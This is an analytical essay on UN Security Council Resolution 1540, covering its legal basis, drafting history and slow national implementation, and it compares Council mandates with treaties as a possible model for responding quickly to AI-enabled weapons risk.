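# Fast adoption, slow implementation: Security Council mandates, Resolution 1540 and AI-enabled weapons risk

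## How a Security Council vote becomes a duty and then a national law

The United Nations Security Council, the fifteen-member body with primary responsibility for international peace and security, unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004. The resolution requires every UN member state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the missiles and other unmanned systems that deliver them, away from non-State actors, meaning people and groups who do not act under the lawful authority of a state. Terrorists were the main concern, but *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, 2004) notes that the definition is broad enough to include a company that transports chemical weapons without government authorisation.

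Resolution 1540 bound all UN members on the day of the vote. The national laws it requires came much more slowly, and many were still missing twenty years later. This history matters for artificial intelligence because the help that AI systems can give a would-be weapon maker may change within months. A Council vote is one of the few legal instruments that could reach every government about as quickly. How useful that speed is depends on what a vote achieves by itself and what it leaves to national governments and parliaments.

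### The Charter powers behind the vote

The Council's power rests on a treaty, the UN Charter, which states signed in San Francisco on 26 June 1945. It took effect on 24 October 1945, once the five permanent members of the Council (China, France, the Soviet Union, whose seat Russia now holds, the United Kingdom and the United States) and a majority of the other signatories had ratified it. Article 25 of the Charter commits all UN members, now 193 states, to "accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". A state that had no vote on Resolution 1540 therefore consented to it only in the sense that, by joining the UN, it accepted the procedure that produced it.

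Chapter VII of the Charter sets out what the Council can do about threats to the peace. Under Article 39, the Council first determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then make recommendations or decide on measures. Article 41 covers measures short of armed force. It lists sanctions such as cutting trade, transport and communications and breaking off diplomatic relations, but the Council can choose others. Article 42 covers military action. Below, "Chapter VII resolution" means a Council decision on a threat to the peace that member states must carry out. The preamble of Resolution 1540 affirms that the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is such a threat. The resolution does not authorise force. It invokes Chapter VII without naming an article, which Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst describe as the Council's normal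 practice.

Under Article 27, a decision of this kind needs nine of the fifteen votes, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Taken literally, this would let a permanent member block a text by abstaining. The International Court of Justice rejected that reading in its *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971* on South Africa's presence in Namibia, because the Council had long treated abstention as no obstacle, so only a vote against counts as a veto. The Court also held that a decision binds states outside the Council and Council members that voted against it. Nine governments can therefore bind the other 184 UN members, and a single permanent member can stop a text that the other fourteen Council members support.

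Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a Charter obligation prevails over a conflicting obligation under any other international agreement. A 2022 textbook chapter, *The Legal Nature of the Security Council*, traces how courts have applied this rule to Council decisions. In the Lockerbie cases of 1992, Libya relied on the Montreal Convention, a treaty on crimes against civil aviation. The International Court of Justice found, at least on a preliminary view, that the duty to carry out a Council resolution prevailed over the Convention. This priority does not extend to peremptory norms, the small group of rules from which no state may depart. It also applies only between international obligations and does not change any country's national law. In the Kadi litigation, the EU's Court of Justice tested regulations that carried out Council sanctions against EU law alone.

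Before 2001 the Council had used Chapter VII for particular conflicts, countries or conduct. Resolution 1373, which followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, imposed duties on all states against terrorism in general. It was the first legislative resolution, meaning one that places general, open-ended duties on all states and does not address a single conflict or country. Resolution 1540 was the second, and in 2004 some governments doubted that fifteen states should make rules for everyone in this way. *The Legal Nature of the Security Council* defends the practice on the ground that Article 39 does not limit a "threat to the peace" to a specific threat. That reading seems right, since the article refers to "any" threat. But the chapter also warns that if the Council legislated routinely, states might stop complying, whatever their legal obligations.

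### The treaty route

A treaty takes longer to become binding than a Security Council resolution. Governments negotiate and adopt a text, then sign it, though signing normally does not yet commit them to its terms. Each state then ratifies the treaty under its own constitutional process, often with a vote in parliament, and deposits a formal instrument. The treaty enters into force once the conditions written into it are met, and from that date it binds only the states that have chosen to ratify it.

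A treaty usually enters into force after a set number of states have ratified it. The UN convention against transnational organised crime (the Palermo Convention), for example, took effect on the ninetieth day after the fortieth state had deposited its instrument (Beenakker, 2018). The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the rules for making treaties, opened for signature on 23 May 1969 but did not enter into force until 27 January 1980 (LegaCarta treaty database, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*).

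A duty created by a Council vote needs no signature or ratification, but states must still carry it out through national implementation, meaning laws, regulations, licensing, inspection and penalties. Treaties require the same work. *Is the UNTOC working?* (2024), an assessment of the Palermo Convention by GI-TOC, a research network on organised crime, has a section headed "Ratification does not mean legislation". Some states, however, prepare the necessary statute before they ratify a treaty, so that their law is ready when the treaty starts to bind them. A Council resolution leaves no such interval. Comparing the date of a Council vote with a treaty's entry into force will therefore tend to overstate the Council's advantage in speed, because part of the treaty's delay may be time in which states were writing their laws.

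### Resolution 1540, paragraph by paragraph

The resolution has twelve operative paragraphs, and the first three set out the main duties. The wording below follows the UN Security Council's *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004).

Paragraph 1 forbids states from giving "any form of support" to non-State actors that try to develop, acquire, manufacture, possess, transport, transfer or use the weapons or their means of delivery.

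Paragraph 2 requires every state to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-State actors from doing any of those seven things, in particular for terrorist purposes. The laws must also prohibit attempting, assisting or financing such acts, or taking part in them as an accomplice. Although the paragraph does not use the word "criminal", attempts and accomplices are categories of criminal law, and it is hard to see how a state could comply without creating offences.

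Paragraph 3 requires domestic controls over the weapons, their means of delivery and "related materials", a term that covers equipment and technology too. It has four parts:

- (a) measures to account for these items and keep them secure in production, use, storage and transport;
- (b) physical protection;
- (c) border controls and policing against illicit trafficking and brokering;
- (d) controls on export, transit, trans-shipment and re-export, on the related finance and transport services, and on end users, with criminal or civil penalties for violations.

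These controls apply to everyone who handles the items, including state bodies, so paragraph 3 reaches further than the resolution's focus on non-State actors suggests. *All About Operative Paragraph 3 (c) and (d)* (2024), a guide from UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute, describes the aim as securing an item at every stage from production to end user.

In paragraph 4 the Council set up the 1540 Committee, a subsidiary body of all fifteen Council members, to report on implementation. The same paragraph calls upon states to send a first report within six months on the steps they "have taken or intend to take". The Committee's *Guidelines for Reporting* give the due date as 28 October 2004 and leave format and content to each state. The Committee cannot punish a poor or missing report. Its *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* state that it is not a sanctions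 committee and does not investigate violations.

The remaining paragraphs mostly use weaker language. Under paragraph 5, no duty in the resolution may conflict with the rights and obligations of parties to the existing treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. This leaves little room to apply Article 103's priority rule to those three treaties. The duties in paragraphs 1 to 3 still apply to all states, including those that never joined the treaties. Paragraph 6 calls upon states to draw up control lists "when necessary", and paragraph 7 invites states that can help others to offer assistance. Paragraphs 8 to 10 call for support for the treaties, dialogue and cooperation against trafficking. In paragraph 11, the Council said it would monitor implementation and might take further decisions.

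In Resolution 1540, "decides" introduces paragraphs 1, 2, 3 and 5 and the creation of the Committee, while "calls upon" introduces the request for reports and the appeals in paragraphs 6, 8, 9 and 10. The usual reading is that states must do what the Council decides and should do what it calls upon them to do. However, in its Namibia opinion the International Court of Justice treated as binding a paragraph in which the Council called upon states to refrain from certain dealings with South Africa. The Court considers the terms of the resolution, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions the Council invoked and the other circumstances. Under that test, the difference between the verbs in Resolution 1540 is still relevant. Paragraph 4 uses both in one sentence, "decides" for the Committee and "calls upon" for the reports, which suggests that the drafters chose them deliberately.

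Paragraph 3(d) obliges states to control the export of related materials, but the control lists that customs officers need to identify those materials fall under the softer paragraph 6. The resolution defines related materials by reference to items covered by multilateral treaties and arrangements or by national control lists. This definition is least helpful to the states that most need guidance. Asada (2021), in *Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004)*, objects that the Chemical Weapons Convention is the only one of the treaties that contains such a list, that the multilateral arrangements have limited membership, and that national lists exist only in states that already control exports.

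### Which duties need a statute

A government can obey paragraph 1 on the day of the vote, because the duty is to refrain and it falls on the state's own organs. A cabinet may want to instruct its armed forces, laboratories and state-owned companies not to supply a terrorist group, but it needs no new law to do so. The duties that the Court derived in the Namibia opinion were largely of this type. States had to abstain from treaty relations with South Africa where it claimed to act for Namibia, send no consular agents to Namibia and withdraw any already there. Foreign ministries can do all of that by administrative decision. Compliance is harder to judge from outside. The 1540 Committee records each state's measures in tables called matrices. By 2011 these showed that 129 states had expressed a commitment to paragraph 1, according to the Committee's *Report of the Committee established pursuant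 to Security Council resolution 1540 (2004)* (2011). That figure counts declarations, so it may leave out states that complied without declaring anything.

Paragraphs 2 and 3 are different because they concern what private people and companies do. In some countries a ratified treaty becomes part of domestic law, and courts can apply it without a separate statute. The wording of Resolution 1540 makes it difficult for courts to apply these paragraphs in the same way. Paragraph 2 tells "all States" to "adopt and enforce" laws "in accordance with their national procedures". This instructs the legislature to act but doesn't define an offence that a prosecutor could charge or a sentence that a judge could impose. Paragraph 3 raises the same problem in practice, because an exporter cannot apply for a licence until a law or regulation establishes who issues it and for which goods.

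This is why paragraphs 2 and 3 usually need a statute, though not always a new one. A state that had passed a law under the Chemical Weapons Convention met part of paragraph 2 before the Council voted. A government may be able to tighten security at a state-owned reactor under powers it already has.

The resolution sets no deadline for passing these laws. Its only time limits apply to the first report and the Committee's initial two-year mandate. Asada concludes that, technically, no state would be in breach however long it waited. That conclusion goes too far for paragraph 1, which a state could breach within hours of the vote. It is more persuasive for paragraphs 2 and 3, but even there, a state that never legislates can hardly claim to "carry out" the decision, as Article 25 requires, or to fulfil its obligations in good faith, as Article 2 requires. Without a deadline, it is very hard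 to establish when delay becomes a breach. Asada thinks a fixed deadline would have been unrealistic because states' export controls are at such different stages of development.

### Five dates

How fast Resolution 1540 was depends on which two events one measures between. The table separates five dates, using the example of Orvania, an invented state with a chemical industry, a busy port, no seat on the Council and, in 2004, no law on biological weapons or export controls.

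| Date | What fixes it | Orvania |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among Council members | Enough members accept a text for it to pass | Between 22 and 28 April 2004 |
| Binding effect | The duty begins to apply to the state | 28 April 2004 |
| First report | The state tells the 1540 Committee what it has done or plans to do | 28 October 2004 |
| Enacted law | The statute becomes law | 10 March 2008 |
| Working enforcement | Officials can license, inspect and prosecute under the statute | 1 September 2011 |

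The first two dates in the table are real. After months of negotiation, the Council discussed the draft at an open meeting on 22 April 2004 and made a few final changes before the vote on 28 April. The equivalent dates for a treaty are the adoption of the text and its entry into force for the state in question, which can be years apart.

Orvania submits its report on time, three and a half years before it has a law. The 1540 Committee accepts reports from states whose legislation is not yet in place. The report describes a bill in preparation. An election then interrupts work on the bill, and the ministries of trade and health argue over who should run the licensing office. After parliament finally passes the statute, the government still has to write a control list, hire licensing staff and train customs officers.

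The implementation lag is the time between when a duty binds a state and when the state's national measures are in place. For Orvania, it is just under four years to the statute and a little over seven to working enforcement. Suppose a trader in its port ships equipment for growing bacteria to an armed group abroad. In 2006, Orvania is already bound by the duty but has not yet created the offence that paragraph 2 requires, so prosecutors cannot charge the trader with it. In 2009, the shipment is a crime, but it probably still leaves the port because customs officers have no list to check it against.

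## The case for the Council: one vote binds every state

In 2004 the main argument for passing Resolution 1540 through the Security Council was that no other body could bind every government as quickly. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, international lawyers at the London policy institute Chatham House, wrote five months after the vote that resolutions of this kind create law "very much more quickly than the usually slow processes of treaty-making". They recorded complaints about the method, but thought that its "speed and efficiency" gave the Council a reason to use it again.

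Someone who holds this view can accept that a state like Orvania had no statute until 2008, because the claim is about the legal duty. From 28 April 2004, no UN member could say that keeping these weapons from terrorists was a matter for other countries, or for the parties to a treaty it had never joined.

### The argument in steps

Put as a chain of reasoning, the case looks like this:

1. Traffickers and terrorists can work from whichever country has the weakest controls, so a gap in one state endangers the rest.
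2. A treaty leaves such gaps wherever a state chooses not to ratify it.
3. A Chapter VII resolution binds every UN member on the day of the vote. No member can exempt itself from a paragraph or withdraw later.
4. Where another treaty conflicts with the resolution, the resolution prevails.
5. In 2004 the threat was urgent and no treaty that covered it was close to completion.
6. The Council was therefore right to act by resolution.

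The claim about weak links drew support from a recent case, the black market in nuclear technology that A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist, had run across several countries. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, recounts how the United States and its partners stopped a German-owned ship, the BBC China, on its way to Libya with parts for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. A factory in Malaysia had made the parts. A network like this can place each stage of its work wherever the law is most permissive, so strict rules in most countries may move the business to the others.

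Many states were outside the weapons treaties. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst counted 191 UN members in 2004 but only about 151 parties to the Biological Weapons Convention and 164 to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so at least 40 UN members were outside the first and 27 outside the second. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had some 189 parties, but India, Israel and Pakistan had never joined, and North Korea had announced its withdrawal. These four were among the states whose nuclear materials mattered most.

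The treaties also dealt mainly with what states do. The Chemical Weapons Convention was a partial exception, since it requires its parties to pass criminal laws that cover private persons, but Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst judged that the treaties as a whole did not deal adequately with private activity. The resolution's supporters repeatedly cited this gap. At the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004), France's representative said that the Council was "filling a gap in the regime", and the United States argued that every state needed adequate controls, whether or not it belonged to a particular treaty or to a group of supplier countries that coordinate their export rules.

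When a state ratifies a treaty, it can often attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of a provision for that state alone. Some treaties forbid this, including the Chemical Weapons Convention for its main articles, so the Council's advantage here is smaller than it first appears. But a Council decision never offers the option. Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, declared after the vote that it would accept no demand for access to its nuclear and strategic facilities and would share no information that harmed its security. In a treaty negotiation, a government with such concerns might have written them into a reservation. In the Council, the statement went into the meeting record and left Pakistan's duties as they were. (The resolution does not provide for inspections in any case.)

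Pakistan did better by bargaining before the vote. At its request, the sponsors grouped the binding paragraphs together so that readers could see where the legal obligations ended. Pakistan also welcomed changes making clear that no state had to join a treaty against its will. It welcomed the word "henceforth" in the preamble too, which it read as ruling out retroactive effect. This probably mattered to a government whose leading nuclear scientist had just confessed to trafficking. A Council member can thus get into the text some of what other states get through treaty reservations. The 176 UN members without a seat could also ask for changes, but they had no vote to bargain with.

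A UN member cannot withdraw from a Council resolution, whereas a party to a treaty may be able to leave it, as North Korea announced it was doing with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The duties in Resolution 1540 have no expiry date, so they last until the Council ends them, and any permanent member could veto that decision.

The last legal argument for the Council is that Charter obligations prevail over other treaties. A state that has promised its neighbour free transit for goods might otherwise argue that it could not stop and license a shipment of chemical equipment on its way through. Under this rule, the duty to control transit should come first. Paragraph 5 does not extend this priority to the three main weapons treaties.

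Governments that disliked the method largely agreed that the threat was urgent. In the open debate of 22 April 2004, Malaysia spoke for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. It recognised the "importance and urgency" of the threat but asked the Council not to rush (UN Security Council, *4950th meeting*, 2004). Mexico, which worried about the precedent, said there must be no doubt about the "urgent need" for measures against actors whom existing instruments did not cover. Spain was more supportive. According to Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, it argued that the Council had already used Chapter VII against terrorism in 2001 and would find it hard to explain why it should not do so again.

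Negotiations outside the Council were also making little progress. Datan notes that General Assembly talks on a nuclear terrorism treaty had stalled before September 2001. She adds that efforts to deal with fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb, had been stuck for years in the Conference on Disarmament, the main forum for negotiating disarmament treaties. In her account, even states uneasy about the Council's growing legislative role accepted that it had to act.

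Several governments accepted the resolution only as a stopgap. Egypt wanted the Council's role to last until states had concluded and ratified an agreement. Pakistan hoped that treaties would soon relieve the Council of its "exceptional responsibilities", and the Non-Aligned Movement suggested using the resolution as a basis for a negotiated instrument. These speeches are good evidence that governments wanted quick action, but much weaker evidence that they wanted the Council to make permanent law. The sponsors added no clause ending the resolution's duties once a treaty existed.

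The inference that a legal duty will produce safety is also weaker than the legal steps in the argument, as the example of the trader in Orvania's port showed. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst qualified their claim, writing that the resolution would remove safe havens "if effective".

### How the Council made Resolution 1540

The idea of a Security Council role predates the American proposal. Early in 2003, Britain circulated an informal paper within the European Union on what the Security Council could learn from its counter-terrorism committee, and proposed a similar body for weapons proliferation. Datan reports general support for the idea.

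In a speech to the General Assembly on 23 September 2003, US President George W. Bush asked the Security Council for a resolution calling on all UN members to criminalise the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction, enact strict export controls and secure sensitive materials inside their borders. Paragraphs 2 and 3 of Resolution 1540 include all three measures. Two days after Bush's speech, the British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, told the Assembly that the Council had not addressed proliferation for ten years and that it was time to do so.

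A first draft circulated among the five permanent members in October, but they did not contribute equally. According to Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, the United States and Britain discussed early versions with each other before bringing in the others, and Russia had its own informal draft. Olberg (2006) writes in *Implementing Resolution 1540* that four permanent members did the drafting and that China was actively engaged only at the very end.

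New versions of the text appeared as often as every three or four days. Datan compared the drafts of 16 and 19 December and found that the drafters had added the words "Acting under Chapter VII" to the paragraphs on national laws and domestic controls. By January the phrase covered every operative paragraph. The drafters also added a duty to enforce domestic controls, where the earlier version had asked states only to take measures, and extended the controls to equipment and technology. These short additions made the resolution much more demanding for states that would not officially see it for another three months.

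Olberg names the exposure of the Khan network in 2003 as one impetus for the resolution. The permanent members had a draft by October 2003, so Khan's public confession in February 2004 cannot have started the process, but it may well have sped it up. In a speech on 11 February 2004, Bush described how the network had been broken up and urged the Council to pass his proposal quickly. Datan doubts, however, that Khan would clearly have counted as a non-State actor under the resolution, because his network was so entangled with the Pakistani state that it was hard to tell on whose authority he acted.

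The hardest dispute among the permanent members concerned ships. From December to February, the drafts called on states to cooperate to prevent "and if necessary interdict" (stop and seize) shipments that would contribute to proliferation. This resembled the language of the Proliferation Security Initiative, an informal arrangement that the United States had launched in May 2003 to intercept such cargoes. The draft of 24 March dropped the word "interdict" and called on states to take "cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking". China was the last of the five to agree, and Datan writes that it did so only after the word was removed. Olberg gives Russia more of the credit for weakening the link with the initiative. Either way, the United States gave up a provision it wanted in exchange for agreement.

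The United States also gave way on follow-up. Before the March draft, states were to report to the Council's President or the UN Secretary-General. The March draft introduced a committee, whose term was at first limited to six months. The United States had resisted any such mechanism and accepted the committee in its final form only about two weeks before the vote.

On 24 March 2004 the permanent members officially shared the text with the Council's ten elected members. Drafts had already been leaking for months, which the drafters apparently tolerated. Campaign groups such as the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom had obtained copies and pressed for a public debate. The sponsors met members of the Non-Aligned Movement on 6 April and circulated a revised draft on 15 April.

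The UN Security Council held an open debate on the draft on 22 April, and more than thirty states from outside the Council spoke. Such debates are unusual for a text still under negotiation. Egypt's representative said he was surprised that the sponsors wanted a vote before the end of the month. After the debate, the sponsors added a preambular paragraph encouraging states to carry out their disarmament treaties, and they gave the Committee a two-year term, which the European Union had requested. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst considered the resulting changes "very few", and Olberg quotes one country's complaint that it had struggled to get the chance to speak, "only to be ignored in the end".

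According to Pakistan, the sponsors revised the draft three times after it reached the full Council. On 28 April, France, the Philippines, Romania, Russia, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States put it forward, and all fifteen members voted for it. The vote came seven months and five days after Bush's request.

### When to start the clock

The duty in Resolution 1540 applied as soon as the Council voted, so its effect can fairly be called "instant". How long the resolution took overall depends on whether one counts the seven months before the vote.

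| Starting point | Date | Time until the duty bound all members |
|---|---|---|
| Britain circulates its paper in the EU | Early 2003 | More than a year |
| Bush asks the Council for a resolution | 23 September 2003 | 218 days |
| The permanent members see a first draft | October 2003 | 180 to 210 days |
| Bush urges quick passage | 11 February 2004 | 77 days |
| Elected members officially receive the text | 24 March 2004 | 35 days |
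| Open debate | 22 April 2004 | 6 days |
| Vote | 28 April 2004 | None |

The 218-day figure seems the fairest for comparison with a treaty, whose history normally starts with a proposal or a decision to negotiate. It is still very fast for a rule that binds every UN member. But 183 of those days had passed before the elected members officially received the text. Most of the time went on reaching agreement among the five permanent members, which the Council's procedure did nothing to shorten. The Charter sets no deadline for such talks, and because failed talks produce no resolution, a list of adopted resolutions will always make the Council look faster than it is.

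A Council resolution can fail even when most members support it. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a US draft to extend the mandate of the expert panel on Iran sanctions, although it won eleven votes, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

A defender of the Council can reply that treaties need great-power agreement as well. A convention on keeping nuclear material from terrorists would achieve little without the United States, Russia and China, so their diplomats would have to settle the same disputes over ships and inspections. On this reasoning, both routes require talks like the private ones that took months in 2003 and 2004, but the Council can then skip ratification and the bargaining with more than 180 other governments. Pakistan's speech at the vote lends this some support, since it described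 the Conference on Disarmament as "paralysed", mainly because one or two major states refused to open negotiations.

The reply is persuasive for rules that depend on the great powers' participation, but not for every rule. States concluded the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines without China, Russia or the United States, and it still binds its many parties. A treaty can start with the states willing to join and add others later. In the Council, one permanent member can veto a resolution, and then no state is bound. The Council route is therefore likely to be much faster than a treaty, but only when the five permanent members agree.

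Resolution 1540 was also a relatively easy case for its drafters. It targeted people acting outside state authority, whom no government on the Council wished to defend in public. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst observed that states such as Britain already had the necessary laws, mostly because of treaties they had joined, and that developing countries with few resources would have the most difficulty. Pakistan said it already met most of the requirements. Other governments would have to make most of the changes the drafters were asking for, which probably helps explain why the drafters could finish in seven months. A resolution that imposed new burdens on the permanent members' own industries or armed forces might take much longer than the 218 days Resolution 1540 took.

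Speed also affected the wording. The sponsors let each state decide the content of its national laws, and Pakistan cited this as a reassurance when it explained its vote. The sponsors also confined their definitions to a footnote, while the Chemical Weapons Convention has five pages of them by Olberg's count. In his account, the Council chose the term "related materials" over "dual-use goods", meaning items with both civilian and military uses, because the established term would have raised controversy and complicated adoption.

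That choice let the Council's fifteen members avoid an argument that every national government would have to deal with later. In the open debate six days before the vote, Malaysia had warned that vague definitions could lead to "time-consuming and painstaking interpretation at the national level", especially where states had to legislate.

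## Two rival views: national law is what counts, or the vote starts slow work

Malaysia's warning concerned work that would begin only after the Council had finished. Two other views of Resolution 1540 focus on that work. On the national-law view, a duty to legislate protects nobody until a state has passed a law and its officials enforce it, and governments that did not negotiate the duty have less reason to hurry. On the long-task view, the laws do come slowly, but the vote is valuable because it starts the work and keeps it going for decades. This report calls the earlier case for the Council the speed view.

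### The national-law view

The trader in Orvania's port could ship equipment as easily the day after the vote as the day before. The resolution's supporters did not dispute this. In the Security Council debate of 22 April, France said that the Council could not take the necessary measures for states and could only require them to do so. On the national-law view, the date that matters is therefore when a customs officer can lawfully stop the shipment.

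Talmon (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislator*, accepts that Council legislation is powerful in theory, because general rules can be in place before the next terrorist group forms. In practice he finds it full of problems, above all unclear texts and poor prospects for implementation. In his view nobody can monitor whether 191 states have adopted, let alone enforced, complex criminal, financial and export laws, though it may be possible to monitor whether states have cut trade or broken off diplomatic relations. He also warns against treating a report to a committee as compliance.

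Talmon compares Resolutions 1373 and 1540 to EU directives, which bind member states to a result but let them choose the means. The European Commission, which monitors directives, had about 24,000 permanent staff for twenty-five countries, while about twenty experts analysed the reports that all UN members submitted under Resolution 1373. Most Commission officials do other work, so the gap in monitoring staff is smaller than these figures suggest. Talmon does not mention that directives also set a deadline for legislating, and that the EU's Court of Justice can fine a state that keeps missing it. Resolution 1540 sets no such deadline, and the 1540 Committee cannot fine states.

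The resolution also gives national drafters little guidance. It asks for "appropriate" and "effective" laws but contains no criteria for judging either, as Ahlström (2007) points out in the *SIPRI Yearbook*, an annual survey by a Stockholm peace research institute. The Council also published no drafting record that could help clarify ambiguous terms. In the open debate, South Africa had warned that the lack of a control list could cause problems well beyond the arms trade, since hospitals, universities, veterinary clinics and agricultural research centres may all handle materials that could also be used in a weapons programme.

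Two years after the vote, on 27 April 2006, the Council adopted Resolution 1673. In it, the Council repeated the requirements of Resolution 1540 and called on states that had not yet reported to do so "without delay", again without setting a date. Ahlström finds it unusual that the Council had to repeat a decision its members were already bound to carry out. He thinks at least some Council members had realised that adopting Resolution 1540 "was not the quick fix they may originally have expected".

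### Why consent might affect speed

So far the argument would apply to any duty to legislate, including one in a treaty. The objection specific to the Council is that governments are slower to carry out a text they didn't write.

India made this case most fully. It accepted that time was short, and it had itself sponsored General Assembly resolutions on keeping these weapons from terrorists. But it told the UN Security Council that agreements in this field should be "multilaterally negotiated, not imposed". It cited the example of Resolution 1373, which the Council had also adopted unanimously. India saw limits in how states had carried out that resolution, and thought its reporting rules had produced repetitive paperwork "without commensurate results on the ground". The day before the vote on Resolution 1540, India's ambassador, Nambiar (2004), told the Council's president in *Letter dated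 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India* that India generally supported the draft. But it would not accept "externally prescribed norms or standards" on matters within its Parliament's jurisdiction if they conflicted with its constitution, national interests or sovereignty.

Pakistan objected to obligations that governments and "sovereign legislatures have not freely accepted". It voted for Resolution 1540, but told the UN Security Council it shared the general view that the Council "cannot legislate for the world". Indonesia endorsed the Non-Aligned Movement's call for more time and a negotiated instrument, and argued that states could take on legal obligations only voluntarily. Cuba said that states should consent by signing and ratifying an agreement.

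Some governments that wanted the resolution made a milder version of the same point that is harder to dismiss as a defence of sovereignty. New Zealand said the text would not achieve its aim unless member states accepted it. Japan wanted "active — not passive" cooperation, especially from developing countries, and asked the Council to encourage technical help with passing the necessary laws.

Weak consent could delay a statute because negotiating and ratifying a treaty helps prepare a country to pass one. In the negotiations, officials from the ministries that will have to apply the text can argue over its clauses, and they learn what each one requires. Their government may win concessions it can show to parliament, and ratification gives legislators a reason to discuss the subject. Most countries go through none of this when the Council creates the obligation by vote. Ahlström records a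 complaint from several states that their legislatures would be obliged to pass laws before they had played their constitutional part in accepting the obligation. A parliament in that position can delay the bill indefinitely without rejecting it, with the same effect on the trader in the port.

Legal scholars made the objection more general. Marschik (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislator*, writes that states have traditionally been free to stay out of a treaty, or to object persistently while a customary rule is forming, and that they make law as legal equals. Council legislation overrides both principles. At a panel in New York in November 2004, the lawyer Thomas Franck called such legislation a tantalising short cut and contrasted it with the twelve years of negotiation on the Law of the Sea Convention. Chesterman (2006), reporting on the panel in *The Security Council as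 World Legislator*, adds that implementation still depends on whether member states comply, so the Council's decisions will need legitimacy, which will increasingly depend on who took part in making them.

As a modest remedy, Franck wanted the Council's rules of procedure to require consultation before it adopts a general resolution. Regional and special-interest groups would speak for their members to save time. This requirement might have delayed Resolution 1540 by a few weeks.

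Waiting for consent also has drawbacks, and they can be much larger. Rosand (2005), in *The Security Council as "Global Legislator"*, notes that the General Assembly's talks on a comprehensive terrorism convention had been stalled for thirty-two years. When the Council adopted Resolution 1373, only two states had joined all twelve existing terrorism treaties. He thinks the Council was right to act, but wants it to adopt safeguards so that most states will see its lawmaking as legitimate.

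### Authority is a separate question

Many of the governments that complained about consent also said that the Council had exceeded its powers. These are separate complaints, and only the claim about consent and compliance is relevant to speed.

The argument over the Council's authority to legislate predates Resolution 1540. Szasz published *The Security Council Starts Legislating* in 2002, in response to Resolution 1373. Ahlström and Rosand both reject the main objection, that Chapter VII covers only specific situations. Some critics also argue that the UN Charter's provisions on armaments in general allow the Council and the General Assembly only to make recommendations. Ahlström nevertheless concludes that nothing in the Charter puts Resolution 1540 manifestly beyond the Council's powers.

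None of this predicts when a parliament will pass a law. A government can think the Council overstepped and still have strict controls. Pakistan, by its own account, already met most of the requirements, and India said it was committed to effective and comprehensive export controls. So the two governments most often quoted against the resolution were not obvious candidates for delay. A small state that had no objection to the Council's authority, but no lawyer free to draft a bill, may have been much more likely to delay.

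The two claims do overlap. Rosand suggests that doubts about legality could make states less willing to carry out the resolution, and Ahlström tries to use implementation to measure how far states had accepted it. By his account, about a third of UN members had never reported by early 2007, and he infers that acceptance was "still far from universal". But he concedes that governments may have had practical reasons for not reporting. This is a large concession, because a missing report doesn't show whether a government rejected the resolution or had nobody available to write the report.

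A comparison with Resolution 1373 is more informative. Lavalle (2004), in *A Novel, If Awkward, Exercise in International Law-Making*, observes that Resolution 1373 imposed rules the General Assembly had already endorsed, while Resolution 1540 imposed entirely new ones. Marschik adds that Resolution 1540 provoked much more intense reactions. If consent affects speed, states should have responded faster to Resolution 1373, and they did. Figures in Ahlström show that 112 states had reported under it by the end of 2001, about three months after the vote, while 59 had reported under Resolution 1540 by its six-month deadline. However, the Council adopted Resolution 1373 seventeen days after the September 11 attacks, and the shock of those attacks may explain the difference just as well. The consent argument is plausible, but none of these sources shows that a particular state legislated late because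 it had not negotiated the text.

### The long-task view

In 2004 the United States and Britain, which sponsored the resolution, told the UN Security Council that they did not expect states to have finished implementing it by their first reports. Chile was more hopeful and thought two years was a realistic period for passing national laws.

By 2006 the Council's view had changed, and in Resolution 1673 it described full implementation as "a long term task" that would need continuous effort at national, regional and international levels. It lengthened the 1540 Committee's mandate accordingly. The initial term in 2004 was two years, and the Council added two more in 2006 and, after further renewals, ten in 2022. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2663 (2022)* (2022) extended the mandate to 30 November 2032, more than 28 years after the original vote.

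A supporter of the long-task view would not see these extensions as an admission of failure. Controls on dangerous materials need statutes, inspectors, laboratories and trained customs officers, and no Security Council procedure can produce these in a few months. The vote can establish early that every state is obliged to do this work, which gives later efforts a basis.

The best evidence for this comes from *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* (2024), a case study by the Stimson Center, a Washington policy institute, that looks for lessons for rules on cyberspace. It describes the Committee's matrix as instrumental in helping governments understand their responsibilities. In cyberspace, by contrast, the UN has agreed broad norms of responsible behaviour, but states have not fully agreed what they must do to show that they comply.

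The matrix partly addresses the complaint about vague drafting. A ministry that cannot tell what "appropriate effective laws" means can at least check which of the matrix's fields are empty. The Stimson Center also finds that exchanging model laws and effective practices has led to a shared understanding of the disputed words. But the Committee never produced a technical reference guide, which the Council had asked it in 2011 to consider producing.

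The duty also outlasts the governments that first received it. A minister who takes office in 2015 inherits it, and a civil servant who wants a licensing office can cite it in a budget dispute with the finance ministry. Britain made a similar argument in 2004, saying that a Chapter VII basis would give states "the increased authority they need" to introduce strong domestic measures. Ahlström notes that the Committee stressed the resolution's binding status several times in its 2006 review. The Committee reminded states without sensitive materials, some of which might have thought they needed no controls, that the duty applied to them too.

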